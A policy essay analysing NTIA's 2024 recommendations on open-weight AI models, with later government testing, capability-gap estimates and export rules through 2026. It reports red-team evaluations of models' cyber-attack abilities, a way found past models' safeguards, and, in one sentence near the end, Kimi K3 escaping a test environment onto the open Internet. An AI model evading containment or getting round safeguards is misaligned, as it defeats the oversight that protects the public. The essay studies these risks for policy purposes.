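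Critics should say which ability they fear and how someone could test for it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security partly did this by naming two dangers. Before a model's release, testers could remove its safeguards, train it further, and find that it does not make either danger substantially easier to bring about. The warning would then be wrong for that model. People would still have to put a number on "substantially", and testers might miss something, but these are ordinary problems of measurement. The Center for AI Policy's recommendation about "high-risk" models needs similar detail, because it cannot guide a decision until somebody says what makes a model high-risk.

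Some arguments against restriction are protected from evidence in the same way. Someone who accepts only a completed catastrophe as proof of danger can dismiss every uplift experiment and foiled plot, and could still dispute the marginal risk after an attack. Nobody could meet this standard in time to prevent the catastrophe, although it sounds rigorous.

Restrictions would make the record harder to interpret. If a government restricted open weights and no catastrophe followed, supporters would say that the policy had worked, opponents would say that there had never been any danger, and the record would be consistent with both explanations. Comparing countries with different rules would not help much, because people in one country can download weights published in another.

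It is therefore important for people to say, before the results come in, which results would change their minds. A critic could state which test result would make a model safe enough to release, and a defender could state which would justify holding it back. Few commenters to NTIA did either. OpenAI's proposal for testing the most expensive models came closest, but it did not specify what result would count as a high risk.

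## The monitoring the report asked for in place of restrictions

NTIA wanted the government to decide in advance what evidence would change its position, something few commenters had done. Officials would list the risks that future open-weight models might bring, choose a measurable indicator for each, and set the value at which they would consider acting. The three steps were to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act on the evaluation.

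NTIA also considered having the government accept open weights without further action, or promote them through subsidies and procurement rules. It acknowledged that a hands-off policy would put the least regulatory burden on developers and fit the government's habit of leaving new technologies largely to the market. It rejected the hands-off policy because significant risks might still emerge, and the government would find it harder to understand them or prepare a response if it took no part.

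Monitoring also had drawbacks. Many parts of the government would need staff and money for it, small companies might struggle to afford compliance, and compulsory disclosures could expose trade secrets. NTIA warned that if the government did it badly, monitoring could drain public money "without substantially mitigating risks".

### Collecting evidence

NTIA proposed auditing mainly closed models, because it thought that what they can and cannot do was a good guide to what open models would do later. It said the government should encourage audits of certain closed models, especially those more capable than the best open ones, and require them where it had the legal authority. The government or independent bodies could carry them out. As an example, NTIA cited the plan of the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, to test leading models before and after deployment.

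NTIA wanted the government to set criteria for which open-weight models should be tested before their weights were published, and to make the results public as far as possible. This is the closest the monitoring plan comes to a precondition for release, but NTIA did not say there what should happen to a model that did badly in the tests.

The government would also do its own research and support outside research with grants and access to computing power. NTIA asked for work on CBRN weapons (biological ones in particular), cyberattacks, the deception of people, privacy, law and how AI changes what people do. In an endnote, it said that some evidence was already coming in. Section 4.2(a) of Biden's order provided for developers of certain models to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. This reporting depended on the order staying in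 force.

The third kind of collecting was a portfolio of "risk cases", which should include unlikely ones. For each case, officials would keep

1. one or more leading indicators;
2. a threshold for each indicator; and
3. a set of policy responses that could reduce the risk.

A leading indicator measures something that open-weight models do not have yet but will, such as the abilities of the best closed models. Another indicator is how quickly open models are gaining on closed ones at complex tasks, which could show that an open model is about to catch up. Indicators can also cover social conditions, such as how widely people have adopted an AI system or how easily someone can buy materials that would be dangerous in combination with AI. A count of crimes committed with open models, by contrast, can only rise after people have been hurt. NTIA wanted earlier warnings because harms from open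 models are difficult to undo once the weights are public.

Early warnings can be wrong. An ability seen in a closed model might not spread as expected if the developers of open models leave dangerous material out of the training data or stop publishing their best models. If officials set a threshold low enough to catch every real danger, they will sometimes consider restricting a model that would have done no harm, while a higher threshold would let them act with more confidence but perhaps too late. NTIA did not say which mistake it would rather risk, though it asked officials to fully consider the benefits of open models when setting thresholds.

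### Evaluating evidence against the clock

"Policymaking runway" is NTIA's term for the time between a leading closed model achieving a capability and an open-weight model achieving it. A restriction works best before an open model has the capability, so a warning has to come early enough for the government to choose a response and put it into force before the runway ends.

Suppose open models gain some dangerous ability 12 months after closed models do. If testers need two months to establish that a closed model has the ability, officials take nine months to choose a response, and putting it into force takes another six, the restriction arrives five months too late. Nine months is a reasonable assumption, since Biden's order gave NTIA 270 days just to consult the public and write its recommendations. If officials had agreed on a response beforehand and could put it into force within three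 months of the testing, they would finish with seven months to spare. They would have much less room now, since the UK's AI Security Institute recently put the gap in cyber abilities at four to seven months.

Preparation is therefore important. In an endnote, NTIA quoted the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's request that the government have export controls ready for use "when and if they become relevant". The responses attached to each risk case would serve the same purpose if someone drafted them in enough detail to use.

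The runway is also hard to measure. Nobody knows its length for a given capability until an open model has caught up, so officials would have to estimate it from earlier capabilities, and the lag in writing software may be a poor guide to the lag in biology. The runway starts when a closed model achieves the capability, even if the government finds out later. If a company uses a model internally for four months before any outsider tests it, four months of the runway are gone. Audits of closed models would help only if auditors saw the models early.

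The second part of the evaluation was to decide which models deserve attention. NTIA considered the number of parameters too crude a measure and listed ten factors, including the computing power used in training, the quality and confidentiality of the training data, the range of tasks a model can do, its measured performance, the kinds of information it handles (such as genetic data) and how many people use it. NTIA gave the factors no weights and said their importance would vary with the situation. This is a fair starting point, but it means two agencies could look at the same model and disagree about whether to monitor it.

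Falling costs further complicate the choice, an effect NTIA discussed only in an endnote. As training gets cheaper, more people can build a model of a given ability, and a rule covering all such models becomes impossible to enforce. This favors a narrower definition of the regulated group. But developers also get more ability out of models of the same size, so models below a fixed size limit become more dangerous over time, which favors a broader definition. NTIA left the choice open because it depends on what the government intends to do with the models in the group.

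This work requires technical experts, social scientists, lawyers and policy analysts. Biden's order had begun a hiring drive, and NTIA praised it and wanted it to continue. NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, and much of its advice was about building that capacity.

### Acting on the evaluation

NTIA wrote that the government should consider intervening once an indicator crosses its threshold "such that the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". It is unclear how these two tests relate. Earlier in its recommendations, NTIA had said that reaching the threshold is enough for the government to consider intervening, and that officials should already have taken the benefits into account when they set it. Under that reading, the second test counts the benefits twice. It could also delay intervention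 if officials use up months of their lead time debating the model's benefits after an indicator crosses its threshold.

The word "substantially" in the trigger also means that a release would go ahead even if its expected harm slightly exceeded its expected benefit. Elsewhere NTIA wrote "sufficiently outweigh", which is less demanding or at least more flexible. "Substantially" fits NTIA's view that restrictions would impose substantial burdens, and it leaves the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

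To restrict a model, the government could forbid any public distribution of it, including through an API, or let the public use it only on its developer's servers. It could also require a licence before release or order hosting platforms not to carry certain weights. NTIA suggested that existing law, such as the Export Administration Act, might provide the power to do some of this, but it did not examine the legal question in detail. It added in an endnote that restrictions based on a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control would face fewer legal challenges than restrictions based on expressive activity, which American courts may treat as limits on speech.

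NTIA also wanted alternatives for cases in which restricting weights would be unjustified or illegal. These included controls on physical materials, better email filters against phishing, stronger moderation on online platforms, limits on access to datasets about CBRN weapons, and support for victims. NTIA thought measures like these would be the most effective in many cases. An agency could therefore decide that an open model was dangerous and act on that decision without restricting its weights.

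### The weapon example

The appendix to NTIA's report is a template showing how an agency might handle one risk from beginning to end. The risk is that foundation models enable more people to make a weapon, and with smaller teams, so that a malicious person within the United States is more likely to make and use one. NTIA did not specify the weapon.

The report chose two indicators. One is how much specialised knowledge someone needs to make a weapon with the model's help, from a doctorate down to the knowledge of an average adult. The other is where that person can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local store. Evaluators would first red-team the most advanced open and closed models, and experts would judge how much the models helped and whether they found ways to use materials that are easier to buy.

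NTIA then combined the two indicators in a grid of possible responses. In the table below, "Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of models. "Materials" means restricting access to specific materials. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning closed models through an API with certain data, such as biological or chemical data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Specialised bachelor's degree, or hobbyist | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
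|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or Internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
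| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

In NTIA's own example, the evaluators find that someone with a specialised master's degree could use a language model to make the weapon, with materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions. Under the grid, the agency could then choose between restricting certain classes of models and restricting the materials. NTIA wrote that the agency might also decide to recommend neither.

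If the agency chooses to regulate materials, the result depends on how strictly it controls them. Tracking purchases would count as light regulation, and the grid would still list models or materials for someone with a master's degree. Only heavy regulation, such as licences for both buyers and sellers, changes that entry to "do nothing".

If a later model improved so much that a hobbyist could do the same work, heavy regulation of the materials would no longer be enough, and the only option left on the grid would be to restrict models. The grid therefore implies that controls on materials can replace controls on models only while making the weapon still takes advanced training. Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 cells, a surprisingly large share for a report that advised against restrictions. But NTIA meant the grid as an illustration, so the share is weak evidence of what NTIA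 expected to happen.

The two indicators measure what people could do and what they could buy, not attacks, attempts or victims, so tests and market surveys can establish both before anyone is hurt. Under the template, an agency could recommend restricting a class of models even if no catastrophic misuse had been documented. The report therefore doesn't support the view that the government must wait for a documented catastrophe. NTIA did ask for significant evidence of risk before any restriction, but in its own example that evidence comes from testing.

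The template also departs from NTIA's definition of marginal risk, because its indicators don't compare a model with closed models or older open models. Experts would consider the "additional assistance" that a model provides, which suggests a comparison with working without the model. The baseline therefore stays the same from one release to the next, and a series of small increases would eventually move a case from one column to another. This avoids the rising baseline that critics of marginal risk objected to. But to act, the agency would still have to meet NTIA's condition that *marginal* risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits, and a developer could argue that its model added nothing to what was already available. NTIA did not explain which test should prevail.

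An agency must also decide what "can" means. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, only about 5% of the novices with language models completed the central tasks, and a similar share of those without them did too. If an agency were assessing a weapon that took similar work, it would have to decide whether that success rate means that hobbyists "can" make it, and what to do about the people who succeed without a model. Those decisions would determine the column, which largely determines the response.

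### What the plan left out

NTIA did not set any thresholds. It wrote that the template was meant to show how the process might work "rather than suggest specific mitigation strategies and thresholds". In the fact sheet issued with the report, NTIA listed developing thresholds as a task still to be done. The plan, like OpenAI's proposal for testing the most expensive models, called for measurement without specifying which results would matter.

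NTIA did not put any one agency in charge of the monitoring. It addressed its recommendations to "the federal government" or "the U.S. government", mentioned the AI Safety Institute as an example of who might test models, and referred in the template to the agency "responsible for managing the risk scenario" without naming one. It said that agencies already monitoring AI-related risks in their own fields should take the lead there. This makes sense for risks such as nuclear weapons, where the expertise already exists. It works less well for harms that belong to no single agency, and for measuring the policymaking runway, which every agency would need but no agency would clearly have to fund.

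NTIA also proposed no deadline for the first set of thresholds or for reviewing its own advice, though Biden's order had set a deadline for NTIA. In its discussion of uncertainty, it did cite research on planning methods that fix in advance when to re-evaluate a policy as conditions change. It wrote that monitoring would "likely require significant investment" across the government, but did not estimate how much or say where the money should come from.

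The technology news site VentureBeat noticed the gap between the plan and the means to carry it out, reporting both NTIA's admission about capacity and the lack of detail on how the government would regulate models. Other coverage made the plan sound further along. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* accurately described a call for a new federal programme to collect and evaluate evidence, but readers could easily have thought such a programme was about to start.

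NTIA's recommendations on open weights did not include a registry of AI incidents, and of the report's omissions this one bears most directly on the lack of documented catastrophic misuse. NTIA had recommended such a registry four months earlier, in its March 2024 report on AI accountability, along with registries of high-risk uses of AI and of audits. According to *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the registry of "AI adverse incidents" would be a national database with a platform for receiving reports. In the report on open weights, NTIA also did not propose requiring anyone to report misuse. It mentioned "downstream" indicators and said that the government might compel audits and disclosures, but these would mostly cover what developers know, and the developer of an open-weight model generally cannot see how people use it. Reports of misuse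 would have to come from the police, hospitals, victims, hosting platforms or companies that rent out computers.

Without such reports, the record consists largely of what journalists and companies choose to publish. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), similarly described existing incident databases without legal guarantees as mostly repositories for incidents that had received media attention. ARI proposed a voluntary, confidential federal system like the one pilots and others use to report aviation safety problems. A voluntary system might produce more candid reports than a legal duty would, especially from companies worried about liability. Either would have made a continued absence of reported incidents more informative than it was in 2024.

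Some of these gaps are excusable. Biden had asked NTIA for recommendations, not a working programme, and only Congress can provide new money. A telecommunications agency should not decide how much help with a pathogen is too much for a model to give, but it could have proposed who should decide and by when.

### Whether the advice stands without the monitoring

The government lacked the capacity to do what NTIA recommended, so it might have followed the advice not to restrict open weights and neglected the rest. It is debatable whether it could then have claimed to be following NTIA's advice.

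The text gives some support to the view that the advice was conditional. NTIA wrote that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time" and that it should "instead" monitor the risks and maintain the capacity to respond quickly. FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks*, published the same day, gives a similar order, with monitoring and evaluation before decisions about restricting access. NTIA also argued that prohibiting releases would limit the gathering of "crucial" evidence, which is a weaker objection if the government isn't gathering any. Most importantly, allowing release without monitoring is close to the hands-off option that NTIA had considered and rejected.

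On the other reading, the case against restrictions never depended on monitoring. The drawbacks of restrictions that NTIA described are the same whether or not the government monitors risks. NTIA also required significant evidence of risk before any restriction, and a failure to monitor produces no such evidence. It never wrote that the government should restrict open weights if it could not monitor them. Supporters of openness tended to read the advice this way. Public Knowledge praised the decision to preserve openness as "an important policy landmark" and welcomed the plans for greater government capacity as a further benefit. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told VentureBeat that there was not yet enough evidence of novel risks to justify new restrictions, and he did not mention monitoring in the quoted remark.

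NTIA compared three options and chose one, but did not rank the other two. It therefore gave no direct advice to a government that will not monitor and has to choose between restrictions and the hands-off option. Its burden of proof suggests that it would have preferred the hands-off option, though its objections to that option suggest that it would have had serious misgivings. The critics had not faced this problem, because they did not treat monitoring as an alternative to restriction. The Center for AI Policy, for example, had asked for better monitoring and forecasting as well as measures to keep the weights of high-risk models from spreading.

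Without monitoring, NTIA's advice against restrictions goes out of date, as the conditional reading holds, but it does not turn into advice to restrict. Nothing the government did later could change whether restrictions were justified on the evidence of July 2024. But NTIA set no date for its finding to lapse, and monitoring was how the government would learn that it no longer held. If nobody monitors, the finding becomes an old assessment of models that people have largely stopped using. An opponent of restrictions can still cite what NTIA wrote about their drawbacks, most of which do not depend on how capable the models are. But to claim that the evidence of risk is insufficient, that opponent needs newer evidence, which NTIA had expected the government to collect.

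## What became of the monitoring after 2024

The US government collected newer evidence on open-weight models after 2024, but under a different president and mandate. By the summer of 2026, a federal centre was testing the strongest open-weight models and estimating how far they were behind the best closed ones. There is much less sign of the thresholds and prepared responses that NTIA had wanted to attach to such evidence. The government's most forceful step, an export letter in June 2026, was directed at a developer of closed models.

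### A new president and a new mandate

In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. Developers had reported test results under section 4.2(a) of that order, and NTIA had described this evidence as already coming in. The order was also the basis for the hiring drive that NTIA wanted to continue.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST and kept working with companies through voluntary agreements. The Department of Commerce told it to evaluate AI capabilities that might threaten national security and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those to cybersecurity and biosecurity. A laboratory test can demonstrate a dangerous ability, so officials need not wait for an attack under this wording. The wording is less suited to the unlikely cases that NTIA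 had wanted officials to prepare for.

*America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, said that developers should decide whether and how to release a model, and that the government should create a supportive environment for open ones. The administration valued open models because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can run them on sensitive data, and academic researchers need them. The plan told NTIA to bring stakeholders together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models, and left the testing to CAISI. In 2024, NTIA had considered a policy of promoting openness and had chosen monitoring instead. The plan's passage on open models does not name any finding that would lead the government to withdraw its support.

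That support has lasted. The *Straits Times* article *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* quoted a White House official on 24 November 2026 describing "strong support" for open-weight models as the administration's long-standing policy.

### What CAISI tested

CAISI had released five reports on Chinese open-weight models by August 2026, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Its first DeepSeek evaluation, which NIST announced in 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that the company's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The later reports are more useful for NTIA's purposes because CAISI used them to estimate the gap between Chinese and American models in months.

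CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May and put the model about eight months behind the frontier. It combined results from different tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. The method assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, weighted five domains equally, and rescaled the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

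CAISI's scores for three of the models were as follows. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software engineering) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
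| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Combined ability score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

These ability scores imply that on a task DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched models released only two months earlier. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and V4 Pro did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported. The table suggests two reasons for the difference. A developer can train a model, deliberately or not, on material from public tests. Also, nearly all strong models now score above 90% on the mathematics and science tests, which leaves little room for a gap to show. The combined figure of eight months is therefore an average across domains, some with almost no gap and others, including hacking, with a large one.

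In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai had published on 16 June. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and comparable in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which puts it about six months behind overall and four in cyber. The strongest closed models were still well ahead. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, GLM-5.2 captured 21% of the available goals and Anthropic's Mythos Preview captured 57%.

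The third model was Kimi K3, which Moonshot made available on 16 July, promising to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it in 20 of 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models step 28.5.

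Kimi K3 finished the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They added that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Their comparison of overall cyber ability is less certain than usual because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

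This was close to what NTIA had asked for, a government test of an open-weight model before its weights became public. Moonshot still published the weights in late July as planned. An American agency could not have stopped a company in Beijing, but the joint assessment did warn American operators in advance.

### What the tests left out

CAISI ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to compare maximum abilities, but the public cannot use them that way. The measured capability gap therefore tends to understate the marginal risk of open weights, as long as the safeguards on closed models work. An open model four months behind the frontier may still be the most capable model that a criminal can use without restriction.

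CAISI tested safeguards separately. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI described these results as a lower bound on misuse because people who run the model themselves can remove its refusals. CAISI did not test any model with its refusals removed, although such versions are easy to find.

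CAISI's biological questions measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The published tests therefore show that GLM-5.2 is more willing to answer, but little about whether it would help a novice make a pathogen. In the autumn, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had built with CAISI, which the government had by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran about 30 leading models on its 600 questions. The models were right about half the time, and the best about two-thirds of the time. In most cases they also answered questions that they themselves had rated as potentially dangerous. DualChem measures the quality of answers, which CAISI's biological test did not, but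 neither test compared how people perform with and without a model.

The published comparisons also compare Chinese models with American ones, whereas NTIA's runway is the gap between closed and open models. The two measurements currently give similar results because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. They would diverge if an American company published the weights of a model close to the frontier, or if Chinese developers began to keep their best models closed.

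Testing also did not show how people were using the models. On 20 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models, which found that American businesses already use them widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The National Law Review reported that Chinese models handled about 61% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. That figure does not include people who run a model on their own machines. One heading among the committee's recommendations is "Know What Is Running", much the same request NTIA had made two years earlier.

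### An unstable monitor

CAISI gave the government some of the monitoring capacity that NTIA had found lacking, but not reliably. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that the administration had forced out one head of CAISI, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily. Khanna also asked about press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. According to those reports, it had stopped publishing its findings on censorship in Chinese models, though the *AI Action Plan* had specifically directed it to study such censorship.

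Khanna belongs to the opposing party and had an interest in making the management look bad, but a writer in Just Security who had led AI diplomacy at the State Department described a similar problem. The writer recalled that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them. By contrast, UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results seven days after the model came out. So the testers could work fast enough for a lead time of a few months, but whether anyone outside the government saw the results in time depended on officials who had no duty to release them. The same writer estimated that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

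### How long the runway is

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the most careful published measurement of the gap in cyber abilities between open-weight and closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from tasks for technically minded beginners to tasks for experts. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. In a longer simulated attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. These two results give the paper's headline range of four to seven months.

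The estimates since 2024 vary a good deal:

| Who made the estimate | When | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenters to NTIA | 2024 | Open and closed models in general | 6 to 18 months |
| UK AISI, in internal tests | Models of January to September 2025 | Cyber abilities | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, a research group | May 2026 | Open and closed models in general | About 4 months |
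| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Chinese and American models in five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Cyber ability | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Cyber abilities | 4 to 7 months |

Some of the difference between the estimates reflects a real narrowing of the gap between open and closed models. In July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which roughly matched the original GPT-4, then 16 months old, so the longer estimates that commenters gave were reasonable at the time. UK AISI's estimates, based on similar tests in both years, fell from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven months in 2026. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months, based on outside data.

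Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ partly because of how people measure the gap. In May 2026, Epoch AI's and CAISI's estimates differed by a factor of two. Epoch usually relies on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, most of them public. If these benchmarks favor open models, as CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the index will show a shorter gap, though nobody has established that this explains the whole difference. CAISI also measured the distance between the trend lines for American and Chinese models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was only one point on the Chinese line. UK AISI matched each open model with the closed model that came closest to it and counted the months between their release dates.

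The gap also depends on which open model is measured. UK AISI's range describes the best open model at the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in the long simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when released. On that kind of task, DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier.

All the estimates that match models to one another are biased towards short gaps, because they can count only the abilities that open models have already matched. In April 2026, according to UK AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. If the gap of four to seven months held, an open model would reach that level between August and November 2026. UK AISI warned against that inference, because its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps. In late July,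 Kimi K3 had not achieved arbitrary code execution in any task. The gap for those abilities may therefore be longer than any on record.

A gap measured in months also leaves out cost. UK AISI estimated that a full run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with a limited budget could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, so the cheaper model may do more damage than its ranking suggests. NTIA's grid did not include cost.

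A government deciding on restrictions should use the estimate for the ability it is worried about. For cyber abilities in mid-2026, that estimate is about four to seven months. For biological weapons, nobody has published a comparable figure based on what people can accomplish, and UK AISI said its results did not support inferences about other abilities.

### Tests without thresholds

None of CAISI's three assessments in 2026 included a level of ability at which the government would consider acting. Two remarks from that summer suggest that companies did not know of one either. In June, a developer previewed its new models to the government, released them first to a small group of partners, and said it was still working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, suggested that the Commerce Department could publish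 an export category so that developers would know which thresholds concerned it. In August, Just Security still described risk thresholds as something that future measurements would inform. NIST could write guidelines but not make them binding, although other agencies might later adopt them as conditions of government contracts.

The published tests and export measures therefore contain neither a federal threshold for open-weight models nor anything like the portfolio of risk cases that NTIA described. An agency may keep such a portfolio in secret. The House committee's report has a classified annex, for example, and intelligence agencies would have good reasons not to publish the signs they look for. But if the portfolio is secret, developers and the public cannot know in advance what evidence would count.

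These measures also do not appear to create a federal duty to report misuse. The closest equivalent is a state law, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. This will produce better evidence about closed models than about open ones, because developers of open models have to learn of incidents from others. Khanna's sources for Kimi K3's escape from a test environment onto the open Internet in August 2026 were a security company's blog and an article in *Wired*.

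### An export rule that exempted open weights

The Biden administration did restrict exports of some model weights a week before it left office. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, best known for limiting exports of advanced chips, also created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and applications for countries outside a short list of allies were refused by default. The rule did not cover published weights, as the forum post *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out.

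The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, justified excluding open-weight models on the grounds that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. Six months earlier, NTIA had declined to say which was greater. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control. This exemption wrote into law the comparison with already released models that NTIA had used in its test, and it has the same weakness.

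In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. But according to the National Law Review, no document had removed the text from the federal regulations. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department planned to replace the original rule by the end of September 2026 with one that would take effect without prior public comment. Until the old text is formally repealed, the department could resume enforcing it without notice, though that would also restore the exemption for published weights.

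### The order and the letter of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI innovation and security that, according to Mayer Brown, created a way for companies to cooperate voluntarily with the government on the release of frontier models. This partly restored the flow of evidence that he had cut off by rescinding Biden's order. A voluntary arrangement works best for closed models, because their developers can release access in stages and withdraw it later. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an August opinion article in Tech Policy Press, argued against banning open models but also against exempting them from requirements to reduce risk.

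Ten days later, Lutnick sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice and disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with additional safeguards.

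According to press reports that Mayer Brown relayed, the letter followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Mayer Brown's account mentions no attack. The government therefore acted on evidence of what people could do with the models, as NTIA's template would have allowed, and not on a record of harm. It acted within days of the release, and officials who can move that fast do not need a long lead time, at least when a single company can turn the model off.

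The rest of the episode shows the problems caused by having no agreed plan. Nobody outside the government knew which level of ability had prompted the letter, and the Commerce Department revised it after two weeks. The original letter had also cut off far more people than the department was worried about. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The law firm Mayer Brown considered two parts of the department's legal theory new. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had concluded that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

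Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the letter. GLM-5.2 was much less capable than Mythos 5's predecessor, so its release does not show that the government had the wrong priorities. But a letter of this kind works because a provider controls access to the model, and nobody controlled access to GLM-5.2 once its weights were public.

### What the law allows once weights are public

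Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk of open-weight models, but only at certain chokepoints. This is consistent with the regulations, which generally do not cover technology or software that is already public. A control on an American model would therefore have to apply before publication, to the developer's decision to release it. For foreign models, the government can restrict the chips that developers train on or, as proposals to ban Chinese models would do, regulate the American companies that host the models.

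A licence to publish would also raise free speech questions. American courts, including a federal appeals court in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), have held that the First Amendment can protect source code because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. Whether the same is true of weights is disputed. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, written just after NTIA's consultation closed, argues that weights function mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Another Lawfare article disagrees, arguing that language models are models of human expression and have a claim to be "pure speech". Courts should therefore apply strict scrutiny, it argues, which requires the government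 to show a compelling interest and choose the narrowest effective means.

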